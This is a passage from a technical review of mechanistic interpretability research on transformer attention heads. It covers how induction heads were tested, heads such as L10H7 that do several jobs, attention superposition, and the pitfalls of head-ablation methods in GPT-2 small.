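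They scored the hypotheses on all tokens and averaged the absolute change in loss at each one. This prevents improvements on some tokens from cancelling out losses on others, a problem described in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. Cancellation is a risk with induction because induction often predicts the wrong token. For example, one news article mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk". A version with weaker induction does better on "Jazz", and an ordinary average would count this improvement in favour of the hypothesis that weakened induction.

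On the stricter score, the standard mechanism explained 28.2%. Adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and longer matches raised it to 55.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2022 ones, because the tokens and some details of the hypotheses also changed, but the same additions helped.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual tokens and found that the account still often failed on names that had appeared before, such as the "Bat" in "Batiste", even where the preceding words gave no match. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", making a token more likely to be predicted because it has already appeared, as copying heads do in one-layer models. Parroting requires the head's keys to contain information about the attended token itself, whereas the standard account gives them only the token before.

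Results on two subsets of the text supported this. Where induction was useful, the account left about 24% of the effect unexplained (0.219 of 0.907). Where an uncommon token repeated for any reason, the account left about 54% unexplained (0.777 of 1.444). Adding the routes needed for parroting raised the overall score to 73.5%.

The description of what head 1.5 does therefore needed changing as well. It performs induction, but it also copies without a match.

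Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caution that their score tests whether a set of routes is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If a model took a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them would score 100%, and the rest would appear not to matter. So even a perfect score would not have shown that they had found every route the induction heads use.

### Function and mechanism

*Some common confusion about induction heads* attributes part of the confusion to the term having two definitions. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, while Elhage and colleagues described a particular mechanism involving two heads. People often show that a head meets the first definition and then assume it meets the second. In a large model, researchers can use a head's score on random tokens to learn where it attends and what it copies on those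 tokens, but not how it finds the position to attend to.

The post mentions another way to find the token to attend to, pointer arithmetic, which works in models that encode position in the residual stream. An earlier head could find the previous copy of the current token and pass on its position, and a later head could then attend one place further along. The attention pattern and the prediction would be the same as in the standard mechanism, but the keys would not need to contain the previous token. This would be hard to do in Redwood's model, which uses position to compute attention but never adds it to the residual stream.

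In Redwood's model, the tests supported the claims about behaviour. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 attend to the token after an earlier match, and the model predicts worse without their normal outputs. The claim about values needed only a small correction. Three other claims needed revision: that the queries use only the current token's embedding, that the keys depend only on head 0.0, and that the heads match a single token.

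K-composition with the previous-token head is still part of the explanation. *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the standard circuit as probably the best short description of these heads, but leaves open whether it is mostly right with details missing or only a small part of what happens. The 35% score doesn't show which, because it measures how much performance remains when everything outside the account is wrong.

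Even the matching step is hard to explain in detail. An induction head has to match almost any token in a large vocabulary using fairly short query and key vectors, so the model must compress a lot of information. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers with finite capacity?* proposes two detailed accounts of how a model might do this, but quick experiments on a two-layer transformer suggested that neither fits well.

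Induction heads in larger models also vary in how they match. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) found that when the current token has appeared several times, some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B prefer the token after its first appearance and others prefer the token after its last. Some also use the tokens before each appearance, which fits the longer matches in Redwood's model.

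Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches by sound. In a poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". When they split the attention score into contributions from features of the text, the largest came from an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side worked as usual, copying the line break the head attended to.

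The copying step can vary too. In 2026, one researcher trained a language model of about 109 million parameters without the usual value and output matrices, so each head wrote out its keys instead. The model did about as well as a standard one on a measure of induction and much better on a copying test (0.556 against 0.195), but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. This was a single comparison between models of slightly different sizes, but it suggests that induction doesn't require a separate OV circuit.

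### Positional shortcuts that imitate induction

The same researcher had started with a different question, whether induction needs two layers or just two heads that run one after the other. The experiment compared three small models. The first had a single layer with two heads running in parallel, as usual. The second also had a single layer, but its second head could read the first head's output. The third was a standard two-layer model. Each training sequence repeated a random block of 16 to 48 tokens many times.

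These sequences have a weakness that a reader pointed out. Because they are periodic, a model could work out the length of the block and copy from the right distance back without matching any tokens. The researcher agreed that this was possible in principle, but argued that the measurements could distinguish the two mechanisms:

| Measurement | Parallel heads | Heads in sequence, and two-layer model |
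|---|---|---|
| Attention to the token after an earlier copy | peaks at about 0.06 | high |
| Loss on the repeated part | falls from 5.7 to about 2.8 | much lower |
| Matching of each token with itself in the QK circuit | no clean diagonal | clear diagonal |
| Copying in the OV circuit | present | present |

The parallel model did learn a positional shortcut. Its heads spread their attention over a broad band of positions about one block back, which often included the right token. A loss of 2.8 is equivalent to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens, which is much better than guessing among all 256 tokens in the vocabulary but far from exact copying. The model's OV circuit copied well, so anyone who checked only the eigenvalues could have mistaken these heads for part of an induction mechanism.

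The other two models learned induction, which supports the idea that the heads need to run in sequence but don't need to be in separate layers. Some would say that heads run in sequence already form two layers. When the researcher separately corrupted the inputs to the queries, keys and values, corrupting the inputs to the keys raised the loss most, as K-composition predicts.

The varied block lengths rule out a head that always attends the same distance back, but not one that adjusts the distance to the length of each block. Such a head would also get a high attention score and a low loss, and it could also depend on its keys. The diagonal in the QK circuit is better evidence against this shortcut, because a purely positional head doesn't require a token to match itself.

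The attention score also tracks performance imperfectly. In both successful models, it peaked and then fell while the loss kept improving.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, used inputs that separate the two mechanisms directly. Their sequences contain a trigger token `t` followed by an answer `o`, and later the trigger again, where the model must predict `o`. During training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three in each gap, a sequence looks like this:

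`x x x t o x x x t`

The second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. With equal gaps, a second trigger at position $T$ always means that the answer is at $(T+1)/2$, so a model can ignore the tokens and still get every training example right. The test sequences have unequal gaps:

`x t o x x x x x t`

The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. An induction head copies the answer, while the shortcut copies the irrelevant token at position 5.

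Kawata and colleagues showed that the mechanism a model learns depends on how varied the gaps are in training. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gaps of length $\ell$, the key quantity is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

$R$ is 1 if every gap has length 3, and about 0.27 if the gaps vary evenly from 3 to 8. A low value favours induction because the shortcut needs a separate link between positions for each gap length, whereas one token-matching rule works for all of them. The threshold falls as the number of different trigger tokens grows, because training then divides the matching signal among them.

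The proof covers a one-layer model trained in a simplified way, with each token's embedding already containing the previous token. In that model, the attention weights combine the two mechanisms, and the stronger one determines the prediction. A three-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way showed a similar but more gradual change. These results make it plausible that the varied block lengths in the 2026 experiment encouraged real matching, but they don't show which mechanism its models learned.

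Unequal spacing would test that too. After training on repeated blocks, the researcher could interrupt the second copy of a four-token block:

`A B C D A B X Y C`

An induction head at the last `C` should attend to `D`, the token after the first `C`. A head that relies on the block length should attend three positions back (one less than the block length), to the second `B`. Across many such sequences with different block lengths and interruptions, ablating the head should lower the logit of whichever token it was copying.

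## Heads whose explanation changed when more text was examined

Tests for induction use text in which something repeats. A head that passes them does induction on that kind of text, but induction may not apply at most positions in ordinary text. Suppose a head matches earlier tokens at 5% of positions and does something unrelated at the other 95%. A researcher who collects 1,000 examples of repetition will see induction in every one. The observation is correct and reproducible, but "this is an induction head" is still a poor description because it leaves out what the head does at most positions.

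Examining more text can change the explanation of a head whenever researchers picked the task in advance, because they looked only at the positions relevant to that task. A head that does several unrelated jobs in different contexts is called polysemantic. More text often reveals further jobs, but it can also show that two apparent jobs are cases of a broader one.

### Head 1.4 in a model of Python code

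Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting from zero) belongs to a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs, which learned from web text and Python code. Researchers were studying how the model completes docstrings, the comments that document a Python function:

```
def load(self, size, files, mode):
    """
    :param size: image width
    :param files: input list
    :param
```

The next token should be `mode`, which follows `files` in the first line. The researchers replaced argument names with random words and patched activations from the altered prompts into the original run to see which heads carried the information. Head 1.4 did so at two positions. At the comma after `files` in the first line, it attended mainly to `files`, like a previous-token head. At the final `param`, it acted like an induction head, attending to `files` in the line above because that token had followed an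 earlier `param`. Heads in the last layer used both results to find `mode`.

To check that the head behaved in two ways, the researchers wrote short sequences of the form `S A B C S`, with the same token at both ends and three different words between. From the second `S`, an induction head attends to `A` and a previous-token head attends to `C`. When `S` was `param`, or a new line followed by six spaces, head 1.4 attended to `A`. When `S` was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When `S` was an ordinary word such as "lemon", the head usually attended to the start token, which suggests that it was inactive. The current token doesn't fully determine the head's behavior, since in a different prompt the head seemed to do induction from a comma too.

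All of this evidence came from docstrings and a few artificial sequences. A follow-up study sampled 5,000 texts at random from the model's training data and recorded where head 1.4 attended from each position, which gave about 5 million rows of attention weights. A program assigned a row to a behaviour, or a mix of behaviours, if the behaviour or mix accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The most common result was attention to the last few tokens, followed by inactive rows and then rows that fitted none of the definitions.

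The unclassified rows also contained patterns. After a new line with three or seven spaces of indentation, the program failed to classify about 87% of rows. The researchers believed that in most of these, the head attends to an earlier new line with a bigger indentation. In another text, the head attended from `width` to recent arithmetic symbols. Rows that looked like previous-token attention had oddities too. In `collections.defaultdict`, the head attended from `dict` to `collections` more than to the two tokens in between.

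An attention pattern may have no effect on the model's predictions, so the researchers also ran ablations. They wrote a set of prompts for each of three behaviours and, at the position where the behaviour occurred, forced the head to attend only to the start token:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Average probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
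| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attention to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attention to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same change at any other position in the prompt lowered the probability by less than five percentage points on the induction prompts and hardly at all on the others, so the damage came from what the head did at the chosen position. The researchers did not report the same ablation for other heads in the layer, so it is unclear whether head 1.4 is unusual in affecting all three. They counted how often each pattern occurs in the 5 million rows and used the prompts to show that each behaviour can matter, but they did not measure how often or how much each behaviour matters across those rows.

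The short sequences count against one simple rule for head 1.4, that it attends to an earlier match if there is one and to recent tokens otherwise. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow this kind of rule simply by giving the first kind of token higher scores. But the head was inactive in `lemon A B C lemon`, which contains an earlier match, and it attended to recent tokens in the comma version, which also contains one. A single rule that produced all of these patterns would have to be more complicated, and the researchers made little progress on how the head switches between behaviours.

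### L10H7, from names to copying in general

Head L10H7 in GPT-2 small was first labelled from its behaviour on a single task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification, in which it has to name Mary as the person John gave a drink to. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Three heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

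Wang and colleagues checked this with other names. They calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a name, reversed the sign, and counted how often that name was among the top five outputs. It was there 98% of the time for the two unusual heads, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers called the two heads Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

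All of this was correct, but the label described only names because the task contained only names. Someone who had tested L10H7 only on repeated random tokens would have called it an anti-induction head, because there it does more than any other head in GPT-2 small to lower the logit of the token that induction would predict.

McDougall and colleagues' broader account covers both results, because names and random tokens are both kinds of token that a model might copy too readily. In this account, earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier appearance, and its output lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

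McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They first looked at the 5% of predictions that benefited most from the head, which supplied half of its total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these, three things were true:

- A token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
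- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

This sample contains only cases where the head helped, so it can't show everything the head does. The head's weights gave broader evidence. If the head attended fully to a token, that token would be among the ten it suppressed most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, where the head's inputs are messier, the figure was 78.2%.

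To test the QK circuit, the researchers used the vector for predicting a token as the query and the vector for reading a token as the key. In 95.7% of cases, the best match for a predicted token was the same token in the text. But GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. To check this, they replaced the query with the vector for reading a token. If the head were just matching similar vectors, this should have worked at least as well, but the match was much weaker.

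Their main test removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting. From each of those, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit, and they replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence after this change and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence after ablating the head's direct effect on the logits, then

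$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% on the predictions that the head affected most. Other ways of measuring gave different answers:

| Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recalculated only from the predictions of tokens in the text | 25% |
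| The same, with related words and a fitted adjustment for each token | 61% |

L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so many of its effects cancel out in the average loss. They don't cancel out in the absolute change, which is the score Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for induction heads.

A fairly high score is not specific to copy suppression. When the researchers applied their procedure to other heads in the last three layers, it recovered more than 50% for many of them, although L10H7 had the highest score, 76.9%.

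Part of the remaining 23.1% is probably copy suppression that the test was too strict to count, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to some other job. When L10H7 attends to "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" even more. McDougall and colleagues found that when the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not at the top, the most suppressed token was a close variant of it in 90% of cases, such as a plural or a capitalised form. The account of attention also appears incomplete, since L10H7 uses information besides the direct prediction of each token (last two rows of the table). The researchers could not identify this information, or say exactly when and how strongly the head acts.

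Copy suppression still seems well supported as L10H7's main role on web text, because the results from the weights, the examples and the ablation are consistent and these methods have different weaknesses. The older idea that the head hedges may also be partly right. Removing its direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though this could be a by-product of suppressing copies.

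The first label is still used. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists L10H7 as a Negative Name Mover Head in a table of roles from the 2022 paper. The label is accurate for that task, but the table doesn't show that the head also suppresses other kinds of words.

### A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small

Few heads have been studied as closely as L10H7. To get a rough idea of the rest, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic.

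A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as "a digit from earlier in the text comes next". Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads laid end to end. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has a slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the length of the slice suggests how much that head contributes:

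$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, an annotator looked at the ten features with the largest shares, along with text that activated them, and judged whether the features were related. In head 8.1, for instance, all ten involved copying a preposition from earlier in the text. The annotator judged all ten features to be related in only 14 of the 144 heads, or about 10%.

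The detailed count is less stark:

| Judgement | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 (9.7%) |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 (5.5%) |
| Two clear groups | 4 (2.7%) |
| Polysemantic | 118 (81.9%) |

If one or two stray features don't count as a second job, the share of heads with at least two jobs is (118 + 4) / 144, or about 85%.

Kissane and colleagues regard the estimate as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features are related may have other jobs that appear only in lower-ranked features. For example, the survey listed head L1H5 as possibly having a single job, related to successions or pairs, which fits its tendency to attend between words of the same category. But L1H5 also had an unexplained effect on closing brackets in Clark and colleagues' experiments. Handling brackets might be part of the same job, since brackets come in pairs, or it might be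 a second job that doesn't appear in the head's top ten features.

Other errors could make the 90% too high. The annotator classified head 5.10 as polysemantic because its features concerned different topics, but all ten tracked the topic of the text, which could be called a single job. A feature in a head's top ten may also come largely from other heads. One feature attributed to head 7.9 had 49% of its weight there. The autoencoders can also learn misleading features. Calling the 90% a "lower bound" therefore seems too strong, and it is best taken as one annotator's estimate that most heads in this model do more than one thing.

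The researchers checked one case without the autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested two unrelated tasks: copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing web addresses. The researchers wrote prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 separately. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. Comparing it with the other heads in the layer gives better evidence than ablating 10.2 alone would, but the test confirms only one of the 130 judgements.

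The method also cannot explain why a head attends where it does, because it analyses only outputs. It favours features that depend mainly on one head, so it would miss a job that several heads share.

### Two induction heads that the usual test can't separate

Sometimes more varied text shows that two heads with the same label differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5. The survey suggested that 5.1 requires longer matches. If the text contains `A B C` and later `A B`, both heads could attend to `C`, but 5.1 would need both `A` and `B` to match, while 5.5 would need only `B`.

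The usual test can't show this difference because it uses a random sequence that repeats in full. The number of matching tokens grows with every step into the second copy, so nearly all the matches are long and both heads pass.

Kissane and colleagues varied the length of the match. When only one token matched, head 5.1 put on average less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that induction predicts. When two or more matched, the average rose to over 0.7. Head 5.5 started at about 0.7 with a single match and rose less sharply.

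They then took real examples of long matches and replaced the earlier matching token with a random one, which left a match of one token. The original and edited texts make a good minimal pair because the current token and the token to copy stay the same. Average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1, but was still 0.43 in head 5.5. On a random sample of ordinary text, head 5.1 also attended mostly to long matches and head 5.5 mostly to short ones.

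Both induction heads used longer matches in the two-layer model that Redwood Research and later Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, so the division of labour isn't universal.

### Larger models and the line-width head

Most of this evidence comes from small models. In 2026, Luger and colleagues examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 using HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head attends to and writes across a broad sample of text. Narrower studies had already labeled two of these heads.

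The first example is a line-width head, which earlier research had found helps the model count the characters since the last newline by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also does two other things. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two parts, and the head attends from the second part to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. It also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

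The last two behaviours could both be described as joining up what the tokenizer has split. To check whether they are one job, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for its strongest token pairs and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. A more direct test would replace the head with three new ones, each doing one job, and check whether together they reproduce its output. Nobody has reported doing this for the line-width head.

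Even the description of the years was incomplete. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had found no sign of this limit in the attention patterns or in an analysis of the features involved.

Researchers first labeled the second head based on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its letter. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head also acted when the model was about to classify the sentiment of a text or continue a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant. As with L10H7, the first task was one instance of a broader behavior.

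The features for these contexts are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, which supports the idea that the head does a single job. For the line-width head's behaviour on years, the closest features all concerned years. Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head is not polysemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. The description "attends to relevant content" is so loose that almost any example could be made to fit, and they had none precise enough to test against a large sample.

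A third head shows that excellent results on artificial sentences are not enough to establish what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and placed them all in one country, although one was not there. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The head's weights fit this result, since each country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities.

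On ordinary text, this account fitted some examples but not others. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which has nothing to do with places. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The same kind of contrast therefore seems to be at work, but it can't be seen from the words alone. The researchers regard this contrast as only part of what the head does with places.

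### When no single head has the function

In all these cases, researchers could at least ask what one head does. That question would be less useful if models have attention superposition, in which one function is spread over several heads and is hard to see in any single one.

Five heads in one layer could each have an obvious function unrelated to brackets and still put 0.1 of their attention on an open "(". If each head would raise the logit of ")" by 4 when attending there fully, it would add 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which multiplies the odds of ")" by about 1.5. Together the five heads would add 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A researcher looking at each head's strongest examples would see only the five unrelated functions, and ablating one head would remove only a fifth of their combined effect on the logit.

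In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported what they called significant evidence that models spread some attention features across several heads. They trained replacements for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, built from simple features. In one version, each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads, while in another it could use only one head. The single-head version needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer's output equally well, and its features more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection.

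Jermyn and colleagues found a similar result across layers, where an autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer. They asked readers to treat all of these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still suspected that models spread functions over several heads, but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two positions are compatible because a layer may contain several induction heads that do much the same thing. A feature that can use all of them will be more efficient than one that can use only one, so the comparison would favour shared features even though each head is easy to interpret alone. Luger and colleagues want an example of behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head and becomes clear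 only when several are viewed together. They exclude a known group of line-breaking heads because each makes sense individually.

An attention head can be polysemantic without being in superposition. A single MLP neuron can write in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. An attention head can write in many directions, so it could write information about line width in one and about years in another, and later layers could distinguish them using this head alone. Luger and colleagues haven't established whether the line-width head works this way or shares its functions with other heads.

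An explanation may therefore need to cover only part of what a head does, or several heads together. A claim about a polysemantic head needs to specify the text it covers, and researchers can check a random sample of ordinary text to see whether the claim describes most of what the head does. When heads share a function, researchers need to intervene on several of them at once.

Head B5H0 in Panchal's Nietzsche model slightly raises the logit of ")" when it attends to "(". If all four heads in the last block contribute a little, blocking B5H0's attention to brackets might barely change that logit. Researchers could block attention to brackets in each head separately, then in all four together. If the separate drops were small but the joint drop was large, and blocking matched non-bracket characters had no such effect, B5H0's bracket entries would be part of a function shared across the layer,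 and it would be wrong to call them inert.

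## What ablating a head shows: a copying task in GPT-2 small

Removing heads is informative only if the code removes what the researcher thinks it removes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads and found that it removed something else. With a corrected version, Huang identified five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal reliably made the model worse at copying a word. We still don't know what those heads do, and a larger run gave no good evidence that they matter more for copying than for an unrelated task.

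### Zeroing a slice that belongs to no head

GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in its residual stream at each position. In every attention layer, each of the 12 heads $h$ computes 64 numbers, $z_h$, the weighted average of its value vectors. The layer lays the 12 results end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix:

$$\text{output} = W_O \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_{12} \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, z_h$$

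The block $W_O^h$ has 768 rows, so every head can write to all 768 numbers. To remove one head, the program must set its $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. This removes $W_O^h z_h$ and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

The program that Huang audited zeroed 64 of the 768 output numbers after the matrix multiplication, as if each run of 64 still belonged to one head. But the multiplication had already mixed the heads together. Zeroing the run therefore deleted a twelfth of the entries in every head's output, and left the other eleven-twelfths in place for the head it was meant to remove.

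Two heads that compute one number each are enough to show the difference. Suppose $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the layer outputs $(z_1 + 2z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$:

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) |
| Set $z_1$ to zero before the multiplication | (2, −1) |
| Set the first output number to zero | (0, 2) |

The last row still contains head 1's contribution to the second number and has lost head 2's contribution to the first.

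This mistake is hard to notice because the faulty program runs normally and often makes the model worse. Huang used both methods to measure the effect of each of the 144 heads on the copying task, and the correlation between the results was 0.057. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. This is what one would expect if the methods were unrelated, since two random lists of five would share no heads about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001.

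Huang's corrected program includes automatic checks that it zeroes exactly one head's numbers before the multiplication and that undoing the change restores the original output.

### The copying task and its controls

Each copying example consists of four random words, a full stop and the first three words again:

`green lamp door cloud . green lamp door`

The model should continue with `cloud`. GPT-2 small did this correctly on 99.5% of 200 examples. When the model does this well, accuracy is a poor measure of a head's effect because it changes only if another word becomes the top prediction. If removing a head lowers the probability of `cloud` from 0.6 to 0.4 and no other word is above 0.3, accuracy stays the same. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the correct word's probability, which in this example falls by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 nats.

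Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half the examples, then measured those effects again on the other half. This guards against choosing heads that only looked important by chance. The unrelated task was sums such as `Q: 7+12=`, which GPT-2 small always got wrong.

Two sets of controls, each with 1,000 random draws of five heads, provided a baseline. The first set drew from the whole model. The second excluded the selected five heads but took the same number from each layer as they did. The second is the fairer comparison, because heads in some layers may matter more whatever the task.

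| Heads removed | Average drop on held-out copying examples (nats) | Copying drop minus arithmetic drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.139 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | – |

A drop of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the correct word by about 0.66. Huang removed the heads one at a time and averaged the results, so the table doesn't show the effect of removing all five at once.

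None of the 1,000 random draws in either control matched the selected heads on copying, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with this many draws. This was to be expected, because the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Heads from the top of one ranking were bound to be near the top of the other, where hardly any random draw could beat them. The comparison shows that the effects are large and reproducible on this template, but it would give the same result whatever the heads did.

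The comparison with arithmetic is better evidence of what the heads do. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273 nats on average, about two-thirds of the 0.412-nat drop on copying. The difference of 0.139 nats was larger than for most random draws, but 7.8% of draws would be expected to produce one at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result either way. Removing the selected heads again reduced copying performance more than either control did, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

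Heads can pass this test, and those selected in DistilGPT2 did. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.492 nats, compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001).

Arithmetic is an awkward control for GPT-2 small, though. The model gave the right sum a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700, so removing a head can't have damaged a working ability to add. It may have damaged something more basic, such as the expectation that a number follows an equals sign. A better control would be a task with no repeated words that the model does about as well as copying, such as completing familiar phrases. Huang didn't try other control tasks.

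### Five important heads, but no known function

The five heads are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. None of them is among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified while studying indirect object identification in the same model. The two clearest induction heads they found were L5H5 and L6H9, which both attended to the right token and raised its logit on repeated random sequences. They also listed L5H8 and L5H9 as less clear examples.

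Three of Huang's five heads can't be induction heads in the standard sense because they are in the first layer, where no earlier head has added information about the previous token to the keys.

Early heads can still have a large effect on copying. Their output feeds into every later layer, so removing one may corrupt the information that induction heads and many other heads use. That would explain why the arithmetic scores also fell.

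L0H10 may be connected to repetition. Wang and colleagues called it a fuzzy duplicate-token head because it attends from the second appearance of a name to the first. But it didn't attend to the earlier copy on repeated random tokens, and in ordinary web text it attended strongly to the current token. Either attention pattern might be responsible for its effect on Huang's task.

The known induction heads may have missed the top five because several of them do the same job. If L5H5 and L6H9 both copy `cloud`, the model can still predict the word when either one is ablated. Ranking heads by single ablations therefore favours those with no substitute, regardless of their function.

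Even if the five heads had affected only copying, the task could not have shown how they contribute to it. The answer is always four positions before the last word, so a head that always attends four positions back would help as much as one that matches words. A head that made every earlier word more likely would help too. Huang doesn't claim that the heads perform induction, and suggests that finding out what they compute would take activation patching or an analysis of how they respond to different inputs.

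### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Huang used zero ablation, which sets each head's output to zero. A head's output on input $x$ can be written as $m + v(x)$, where $m$ is its average output and $v(x)$ is the part that changes with the text. Zero ablation is simple, but it has the well-known drawback of removing $m$ as well as $v(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $v(x)$. Resampling ablation keeps $m$ but replaces $v(x)$ with $v(x')$ from another input $x'$.

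If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of $v(x)$, the average squared change to the head's output is:

| Ablation | Average squared change | If $\lVert m \rVert = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\lVert m \rVert^2 + \sigma^2$ | 26 |
| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | 1 |
| Resampling | $2\sigma^2$ | 2 |

In this example, nearly all of the change from zero ablation comes from removing a constant that contains no information about the text. Wang and colleagues point out that later layers may depend on that constant, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. A head with a large $m$ could therefore look important for every task. This might be true of some of Huang's five heads. Mean ablation would be an easy way to check, but Huang didn't run it.

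The difficulty with mean ablation is choosing which texts to average over. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that a name had appeared twice. Every sentence in their task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved that information. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, taking a separate average for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information. For Huang's task, the equivalent would be an average over strings of the same length in which no word repeats.

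Resampling can give later layers wrong information, which is partly why causal scrubbing uses it. A copying head may favour the wrong word after resampling, whereas after mean ablation it no longer favours any particular word.

Papers also use the terms differently. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for an intervention that makes a head attend equally to its own position and all earlier ones. This changes only how much the head attends to each position, and the head still averages and writes real values. The intervention would do almost nothing to the bracket-counting head in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, because that head already attends about equally to everything.

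### Holding later attention patterns fixed

Removing a head changes the input to every later layer, which can alter both where later heads attend and what they move. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, which allows all of these changes, from a pattern-preserving ablation:

1. Run the intact model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the saved patterns.

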